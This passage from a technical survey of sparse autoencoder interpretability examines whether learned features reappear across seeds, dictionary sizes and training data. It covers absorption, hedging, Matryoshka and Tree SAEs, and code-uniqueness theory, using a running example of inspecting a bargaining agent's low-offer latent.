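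Gerasimov and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. They compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents at three layers in each of three models. In Gemma 2 2B, the larger dictionary had a smaller share of stable features at every layer, for example 51% instead of 68% at layer 18. But at layer 4 of GPT-2, the larger dictionary was more reproducible, with 9% unstable features instead of 22%. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% with the larger dictionary, while at layer 10 it rose only from 6% to 11%. Larger dictionaries usually agree less when retrained, but an inspector can't assume this for a particular layer.

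A larger dictionary can have more stable features even if a smaller share of its features is stable. In the Gemma example, about 11,000 features (68%) are stable in the small dictionary and about 33,000 (51%) in the large one. A feature picked at random from the large dictionary is therefore less likely to come back, even though more of its features do in total.

Raising $k$ also lowers agreement. In GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$. Lim and colleagues raised $k$ further in Pythia 70M, using 8,192 latents, three seeds and a billion training tokens. The stable share was 64.2% at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$, and only 3.4% at $k = 256$.

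Dead latents explain only part of that collapse, as the figure for live latents showed, and the 0.7 threshold does not explain the rest. When Lim and colleagues replaced it with a threshold fitted to each dictionary's own chance level, the match rate at $k = 256$ rose from less than 5% to at most 15%, while at the two lower values of $k$ it was at least 65.7%. A more likely cause is that the sparsity constraint had become too weak. The activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with $k = 256$ can use half that many latents for each activation, and there may be a great many ways to rebuild an activation from that many directions. Gerasimov and colleagues give a similar explanation for the milder trend in GPT-2.

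The smallest $k$ is not always best. In *Position*, an earlier version of their paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) made artificial activations by adding up 8 directions at a time from a known set of 40. TopK SAEs recovered the directions best at $k = 8$. Recovery dropped sharply at smaller $k$, because the SAE had to merge directions or leave some out, and declined slowly at larger $k$. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a real network. Among the values Song and colleagues tried, from 20 to 640, runs agreed best at $k = 20$ in Pythia 160M but at $k = 80$ in Gemma 2 2B.

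### Reconstruction settles long before the features do

In more than one case, SAE reconstructions have settled while agreement between the dictionaries was still close to chance. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

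In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in full language models. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. One of their measures, loss recovered, is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activation, and 0 if it predicts as badly as when the activation is set to zero. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens brought loss recovered within 0.007 of the reference on average, but only 2.2% of the latents matched the reference under the strict rule. With 50 million tokens, loss recovered was within 0.002 of the reference, and 28.9% of the latents matched.

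Even these match rates may be higher than a dictionary trained from a new seed would reach. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). That would hardly ever happen if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so the runs probably shared a seed.

The gap makes sense because two dictionaries that both reconstruct well have nearly the same loss, and the small difference moves the feature directions only slowly during training.

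Longer training increases the share of features that come back. Among the features that Lim and colleagues found clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. But when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share was still growing, though more and more slowly. An inspector who wants reproducible features should train until agreement between runs stops improving, but still expect some latents not to come back.

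### A change of text matters more than a change of seed

The match rates so far, apart from those of Ghosh and colleagues, are for SAEs trained on the same text. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* also compared SAEs trained on different text. With 12,288 latents, about 55% of latents matched between two SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. The figure was 29% between SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama, both broad collections, and 6% between SAEs trained on RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories. These numbers come from one layer of one small model. They may also overstate the agreement, because several latents could be matched to the same partner.

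This is a problem for an inspector who hopes that a sceptical third party will reach the same verdict. If the third party collects its own training text, it may well get a dictionary without the low-offer latent, even if the latent would have reappeared with a different seed. The two sides would do better to agree beforehand on a text that contains negotiations, because an SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a latent for low offers.

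Most seed studies, including Gerasimov and colleagues', used the same text in the same order for every run, so their rates are probably somewhat higher than an independent rerun would give. Lim and colleagues think the fixed order helped raise the average cosine between a latent and its best match in another run, which was between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model.

### Common and rare features

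Features that fire often tend to come back more reliably. Song and colleagues measured this in TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. The mean cosine between matched partners was 0.514 for the rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.964 for the most frequent, which fired at least 26,700 times per million. Both groups are tiny, with 127 and 33 latents respectively. Most of the dictionary fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens. These latents had a mean cosine of 0.837 with a standard deviation of 0.209, so latents of similar frequency can differ a lot in how well they match.

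Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on artificial data in which some groups of features were more common than others. The SAEs had too few latents to cover every feature, and a disproportionate share of them went to the common groups. A group's number of latents grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that was twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. A rare group got so few that different runs could cover it differently.

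Other studies found a weaker connection between how often a latent fires and whether it reappears. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other runs and the least frequent had none. Between these extremes, however, a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents with a match in every run. When Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from frequency alone, they did only slightly better than chance in Pythia and no better than chance in GPT-2.

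The low-offer latent would be very rare in general web text, so it would be less likely to return after retraining. In a training set made up largely of negotiations, the same latent would fire often. If frequency itself makes a feature stable, the inspector can make the feature more likely to return by training the dictionary on text where it is common. None of these studies tested whether frequency has this effect by changing how often a given feature occurs in real text.

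### Are ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones?

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE gives the most reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2 and found more overlap between seeds with an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. This held for both ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, which use a separate switch to decide whether each latent fires. The result fits earlier work by Leask and colleagues and others, who found that more than 90% of latents matched between seeds in smaller ReLU dictionaries trained on GPT-2.

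Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar result at layer 7 of GPT-2. All the dictionaries in this table have 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures. A HierarchicalTopK SAE is trained to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
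| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about the same number of active latents, 81% of ReLU features were stable, compared with 52% of TopK features. The ReLU SAE also reconstructed the activations less well, but that doesn't fully explain its greater stability. When the two SAEs had nearly the same explained variance, 76% of ReLU features were stable, compared with 62% of TopK features, although the ReLU SAE used 91 active latents per activation and the TopK SAE used 32.

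Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their score is the PW-MCC, the average cosine under one-to-one matching.

| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

One difference is how they chose the settings. Song and colleagues tried six settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so they compared each type at its best setting rather than at equal sparsity. On Pythia, the selected ReLU SAE had the heaviest penalty they tried, and a heavier one might have scored higher. Their ReLU SAEs may also have been much less sparse than their TopK SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues used the same six penalties on Gemma 2 2B, and with 16,384 latents the two lightest left about 1,290 and 910 latents active on each token. Song and colleagues' selected ReLU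 SAEs had heavier penalties than those two, but the procedure did not require them to be as sparse as the selected TopK SAEs, which had 20 or 80 active latents.

Dead latents are another possible cause of the low ReLU score. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including dead latents, and Song and colleagues found many more of them in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia than in the TopK ones. If dead latents scored zero and the live ReLU latents agreed as well as the TopK latents, about 42% of the ReLU dictionary would have to be dead to lower the average from 0.82 to 0.47, which is a large share but not impossible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, so dead latents may have affected their ReLU dictionaries less.

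Which dictionary appears more stable can also depend on the measure. Suppose half the latents in one dictionary have perfect matches and the other half have cosines of 0.1, while every latent in another dictionary has a cosine of 0.69. The second has the higher average, 0.69 against 0.55, but none of its latents passes the 0.7 threshold. Ghosh and colleagues' results include a similar reversal when the threshold changes. On Qwen3 8B, with 50 million training tokens, 29.5% of ReLU latents and 18.2% of BatchTopK latents matched the reference at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.5, BatchTopK was ahead, 49.5% to 41.4%. On Pythia 160M, ReLU was ahead at both thresholds. If these runs did share a seed, the ReLU figures may also be too high, because a latent that died early in both runs would stay close to its starting direction, and the two copies would match.

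The two groups that favour ReLU made this comparison on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. The choice of network could easily matter, since JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, although the dictionary size also differed.

Any of these differences could contribute to the reversal, and it isn't clear which matters most. One could find out by training ReLU and TopK SAEs on the same network at several matched levels of sparsity, setting dead latents aside, and scoring the same dictionaries by both average cosine and the share above 0.7. Until then, an inspector has no good reason to trust latents from one type more than the other.

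### Predicting stability from a single run

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would help if an inspector could tell from one dictionary which latents will come back. Lim and colleagues tried to do this with six statistics that take little compute: how often a latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the length of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate stable features from unstable ones.

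The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia 70M at $k = 64$, the classifier reached 0.869 using all six statistics, compared with 0.610 using firing frequency alone. Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816.

Features in crowded regions came back more often than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. They had expected isolated directions to be more stable because every run would be forced to find them, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. Perhaps crowded regions correspond to important concepts that every run represents with many latents. Accidental matches would be a poor explanation. The rotation test had already made them unlikely, and the activations of matched partners had a median correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the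 features, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

The classifier also works on models it was not fitted to. Fitted on Pythia 70M, it reached an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia 160M and 0.819 on Pythia 410M, close to the scores of classifiers fitted on those larger models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Without that step it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. It also did poorly when fitted early in training and applied late, scoring at most 0.697.

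An inspector could use such a classifier to decide which of several candidate latents to examine more closely. It is less suited to judging a single latent. An AUROC of 0.869 means that, given one feature that matched in both of the other runs and one that matched in neither, the classifier ranks them in the wrong order about one time in eight. The inspector's task is harder, because Lim and colleagues left out the features that matched in only one of the other two runs. With 100 coins at stake on the low-offer latent, a few reruns would be better evidence.

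## Changing the size of the dictionary

The reruns so far have kept the dictionary size fixed, but a sceptical third party may choose a different size. Larger dictionaries usually match their own reruns less closely and contain different kinds of latents. A low-offer latent in a small dictionary may split into several narrower latents in a large one, or it may remain a single latent with exceptions that are missing from its label.

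### Why sparsity rewards combined latents

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the nine-latent dictionary is sparser, so training favours it even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

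The L1 penalty is also lower when one latent represents both features. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and have length 1. Representing a blue square with two separate latents, each with a value of 1, gives an L1 norm of 2. A single latent of length 1 along the diagonal gives $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, a combined latent frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

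Researchers call this effect feature composition. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if they are separate and 100 if they are combined, so large dictionaries have more room for it. An inspector who wants to know whether a decision depends on "blue" will find no single latent for it in the nine-latent dictionary. Three latents each cover part of it, so switching off one leaves the other two in place.

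### Moving latents between dictionaries

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching. They used their eight GPT-2 SAEs, which double in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, they call the latent a novel latent, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller dictionary already had the information and the stitched one now adds it twice.

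Testing every combination would take too much compute, so the researchers sorted the latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, adding a latent to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error if its cosine similarity to every latent already there was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) were novel compared with the smallest, and adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Retraining alone can't explain so many new latents, because 94% of latents had a counterpart in another dictionary of the same size.

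Reconstruction latents from the large dictionary have to replace latents in the small one. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries when their cosine similarity was above 0.7, then swapped each connected group as a whole, which usually left fewer latents active. In some groups, one latent in the small dictionary was linked to several in the large one. This is feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a broad one. In other groups, one latent in the large dictionary was linked to several in the small one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square".

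The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, so an inspector who finds no latent for a property can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it. But they don't show that every possible dictionary is incomplete. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

Results from the second model, Gemma 2 2B, also show that the 0.7 threshold can mislead when dictionaries differ in size. In that model, the boundary between novel and reconstruction latents was about 0.4. A latent whose best cosine is 0.5 would count as unmatched under the usual rule, although the smaller dictionary probably already contains most of its information.

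### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues then tested whether latents are atomic. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

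Leask and colleagues also ran a blind test. They gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents the meta-latents belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction worsened only slightly. Many latents in a large dictionary therefore seem to be approximate combinations of latents in a small one.

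But the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition leaves out nearly half of the variation among these latents. It also doesn't show that the smaller parts are the network's own units, since a meta-SAE with a different size or sparsity level could well give different parts. The result concerns only the geometry of the directions. Finding out whether GPT-2 uses "Germany" when it processes "Einstein" would take an experiment on GPT-2 itself.

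### A general latent with exceptions

Splitting can be fairly harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Anyone who finds both can use them together. The researchers measured splitting by building a classifier from the best single latent, then the best two, and so on. They counted an extra latent as another piece of the same feature if it raised the classifier's accuracy score by more than 0.03.

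The same paper describes a more troublesome effect, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues studied it with a spelling task, in which Gemma 2 2B had to name the first letter of a word. The correct answer is always known, so they could check every case. For each letter they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the model's activation without using an SAE.

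In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe and the model both identify that word's first letter correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

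Two interventions confirmed this. Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues then took the "starts with S" component out of latent 1085's direction and repeated the test, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its measure counts a case only if the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect, so it probably misses some absorption. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a different token.

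The training loss explains why this happens. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles and with length 1. The word "short" always brings both. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with encoder rows $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1$$

$$e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$ there is no absorption, and at $\delta = 1$ it is complete. On a different word starting with S, the activation is $f_1$, so the first latent has a value of 1 and the second is silent. On "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$, and the values are $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is

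$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error doesn't penalize absorption. The L1 penalty on "short" is $2 - \delta$, which is lowest when absorption is complete. Many SAEs require decoder directions to have length 1. Complete absorption still lowers the penalty in these SAEs, but only from 2 to 1.41, because the second latent needs a larger value.

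Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where the strength of the general feature varied, the general latent had a value of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone. When the specific feature was also present, the value dropped to 0.22, and it reached zero if the general feature was a little weaker than usual. A milder form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

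### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but small dictionaries have a problem too. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how, if a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, a latent for one feature picks up part of another that is correlated with it.

They show this with a single latent and two features at right angles, where the second occurs only together with the first. Suppose the first occurs alone on 30% of inputs and both occur together on 10%. If we ignore bias terms and use the same direction for encoding and decoding, the reconstruction error is lowest when the latent points about 17 degrees away from the first feature, towards the second. The latent represents neither feature exactly, but it recovers some of the second while losing little of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove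 the tilt, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as one that points along the first feature.

The latent represents the first feature correctly if the two features are independent, but it also includes a negative component of the second if they occur together less often than chance would predict.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones more than chance would predict. They compared the result with the same SAE trained just as long without the extra latents. The old directions moved most in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but they still moved somewhat at 65,536, the largest size tested.

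In one case, the added latent fired on style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. It had contained some of the style-sheet feature until that feature got its own latent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size that makes it worse | Larger | Smaller |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
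| Relation between the features | General and specific | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent or weak in some cases | Direction mixed with another feature |

An inspector can't avoid both problems by choosing a dictionary size. If low offers in the training text usually come with rude language, a small dictionary's low-offer latent may also represent some rudeness, and steering the agent with it would change both its offers and how rude it is. A large dictionary may separate the two, but its low-offer latent may then fail to activate on some low offers.

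### Why an optimal dictionary leaves out hierarchies

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that better training can't remove the exceptions under the standard L1 objective, because even an ideal solution has them. The theory assumes the best possible coefficients for each activation, so it doesn't account for the limits of a real encoder.

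If a dictionary is optimal, no small change to its coefficients can lower the loss. Dorrell derives from this a condition that every optimal set of latents must meet. For two latents $i$ and $d$ whose lowest value is zero, it implies

$$\min_{z_d = 0} \frac{z_i}{\bar{z}_i} \;\le\; 1 - \cos(w_i, w_d) \;\le\; \max_{z_d = 0} \frac{z_i}{\bar{z}_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is latent $i$'s value on an input, $\bar{z}_i$ is its average over the data, and $w_i$ and $w_d$ are the decoder directions of latents $i$ and $d$. The minimum and maximum are over the inputs on which latent $d$ is off.

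Now let $d$ be "dog" and $i$ be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off as well, so both the minimum and the maximum are zero. The cosine must then be 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent for dogs and a separate one that fires only on some of the same inputs. Splitting and absorption both stop the latents from firing together. Splitting gives each breed its own latent and leaves none for dogs in general, while absorption turns "dog" into "dog of any breed other than labrador".

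Dorrell calls a set of latents "unstable" if it breaks the condition, meaning that the set is not an optimum. This is unrelated to whether a feature reappears under another seed. Two dictionaries can both meet the condition and still differ.

Real SAEs seem to match the theory. Dorrell tested about 3,700 features of a GPT-2 SAE, some 14 million pairs, and found no violations on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Violations appeared when it processed French or German Wikipedia, computer code, or activations from other layers. On French text, for example, a feature for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was.

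This gives the inspector an easy-to-check warning sign. If the SAE was trained on ordinary web pages, and one latent fires only when another does in the negotiation transcripts, the dictionary may not suit negotiations. The inspector learns less if the dictionary passes the test, because the condition is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient.

The theory also predicts that splitting has no natural stopping point. If two latents fire on an input, a single latent pointing at that input can reconstruct it with a smaller penalty, just as one "blue square" latent has a smaller penalty than separate "blue" and "square" latents. With unlimited latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point. Fewer can be enough if many points lie in the same direction from the SAE's constant term, or so close to that term that they need no latent. A sufficiently large dictionary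 is therefore no more likely than a smaller one to have the right level of detail.

Sparsity can also push the other way. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an activation is a sum of $k$ related concepts, such as apple and pear, that share a "fruit" direction. Each concept also has a part of its own, of size $\alpha$. Using a latent for each concept costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of one active latent. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ for the single latent plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

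$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the general latent absorbs the specific ones, the reverse of what happened with "short". The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings they tried. They found related patterns in Pythia 160M, though the formula compares only two pure strategies, which trained dictionaries can mix. If $k$ is 1, the shared direction is never the better strategy. An offer usually comes from only one kind of partner at a time, so this effect is unlikely to preserve a general low-offer latent.

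### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Since the usual loss works against hierarchies, several groups have changed it. The best-known result is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It trains several dictionaries inside one another. The main part of its loss is

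$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. On Gemma 2 2B, the full dictionary had 65,536 latents and the smallest nested one had 2,048.

The nesting discourages absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, each name had its own latent, and the general latent no longer activated on either. In a Matryoshka SAE, the general latent would probably be among the early ones and the "Lily" latent among the later ones. If the general latent didn't activate on "Lily", the small nested dictionary would reconstruct that word badly. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a female-words latent without these exceptions.

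On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 in the spelling task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed about three. The Matryoshka latents were also less decomposable, since a meta-SAE could explain 42% of the variance in their directions, compared with 55% for the BatchTopK latents. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train, and its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. On models trained to play chess and Othello, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for the Matryoshka SAE.

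The small nested dictionaries have their own weakness, hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues reduce it by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures, including splitting. But they show that one set of weights can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

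An inspector and a sceptical third party would also have to agree on the nested sizes and weights. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general and specific latents to coexist, but it doesn't record which belong together. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent to a general parent and allows it to fire only when the parent fires. This prevents a child from firing in place of its parent, but a latent elsewhere in the tree could presumably still do so on some inputs.

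Cao and colleagues found that firing together is weak evidence that two latents have related meanings. One of their latents fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "weekdays". Three others fired only when it did. Two of these were also about time, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican", where the time latent, its supposed parent, was only weakly active. They therefore also require both latents' directions to align with a probe for the specific concept. The political latent fails this test because the time latent's direction contributes little to representing politics.

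On GPT-2, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, reconstructed activations better, and contained more parent-child pairs that passed both tests. Tree SAEs also had many more dead latents, because a latent assigned to an unsuitable parent may never fire.

### The low-offer latent in a larger dictionary

Suppose the sceptical third party trains a much larger SAE on the bargaining agent. It has a latent that the inspector's SAE lacked, for low offers from a known partner, and the general low-offer latent is silent in those cases:

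| Offer | General latent, small SAE | General latent, large SAE, stranger | General latent, large SAE, known partner | New latent, known partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| 20% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 35% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The agent hasn't changed and still refuses all these offers. But a known partner who looks only at the general latent in the large SAE will see a value of 0 for an offer of 20 coins, conclude that the offer is safe, and lose the whole 100.

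The usual checks can miss absorption. In the loss argument, absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction unchanged, so its decoder cosine with the old latent would be 1. Its encoder row changes from $f_1$ to $f_1 - f_2$, and the cosine between these is 0.707. The old and new latents would therefore match even under the strict rule, which requires both cosines to exceed 0.7. If a second specific latent took over further cases in the same way, the encoder cosine would drop to 0.58 and the match would fail.

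Checking only the cases where the general latent fires would not reveal the gap either. Suppose the inspector tests 200 low offers, 140 from strangers and 60 from known partners, and the agent refuses them all. The latent fires only on the 140 offers from strangers, and the agent refused all of those, so the original pattern still looks perfect. To find the problem, the inspector has to check all the refusals, including the 60 where the latent did not fire.

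The inspector can find the exception without guessing in advance that it is known partners. The size of each offer is known, so it is easy to train a linear probe for low offers directly on the activations, without using either dictionary. The inspector can then collect the cases that the probe detects but the latent misses, and see what they have in common. The inspector can also compare the latent's values on offers of the same size, because under partial absorption the value might drop from 6 to 1 for known partners without reaching zero.

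The inspector next needs to find the latent that has taken over. Searching for a direction similar to the old one may not work, since the "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. It is better to multiply the value of each latent that fires on the missed cases by its cosine with the probe direction, which shows how much "low offer" the latent adds. The inspector can then repeat the two interventions from the spelling task on the strongest candidate. If removing the candidate weakens the refusal, but no longer does so after the inspector takes out its low-offer component, the candidate has absorbed the general feature.

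Together the two latents cover all 200 refusals in this test. The inspector should still repeat the search on new phrasings and new kinds of partner, because a large dictionary may have other specific latents that these 200 offers never activated.

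## Finding out whether theory guarantees a unique dictionary

If only one dictionary could fit the bargaining agent's activations, the inspector and the sceptical third party could both train until they found it, and they would have less to argue about. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Researchers in signal processing have proved identifiability theorems, and Song and colleagues argue that these carry over to TopK SAEs.

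Whether the activations allow only one dictionary is easily confused with whether an activation has only one sparse code (list of latent values) once the dictionary is fixed. Even if every run produced the same dictionary, two encoders could still describe the same low offer with different latents.

### Whether an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose a dictionary has latents for "blue" and "square" as well as the combined "blue square" latent from the earlier example. A blue square can then be encoded with either the two separate latents or the combined latent alone. TopK allows both codes if $k$ is at least 2.

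This happens because the three directions are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set:

$$\text{spark}(D) = \min\{\|z\|_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\}$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $z$. If the spark is above $2k$, no activation has two different codes with $k$ or fewer active latents each. Two such codes $z$ and $z'$ would give $D(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, $z - z'$ must be zero.

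Any 769 directions in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark can't exceed 769. Random directions reach this maximum with probability one. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary has unique $k$-sparse codes if the activations have at least $2k$ dimensions, so 768 dimensions would allow $k$ to be as high as 384.

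That offers limited reassurance when the directions are nearly dependent. If the "blue square" direction lies just outside the plane of the other two, the three are linearly independent, but an SAE that tolerates a tiny reconstruction error can still use either code. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) warn in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse codes are unstable under noise in general, but prove that they are stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. The spark is also NP-hard to compute, so a fast method that works for every dictionary is unlikely to exist.

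Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

In a dependent set of $s$ directions, the others must cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each of the other $s-1$ overlaps with it by at most $\mu$, so $(s-1)\mu$ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and codes are unique whenever

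$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

How small can $\mu$ be? With $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, there is a floor called the Welch bound, which Nguyen and Shin (2013), in *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, include in their survey:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

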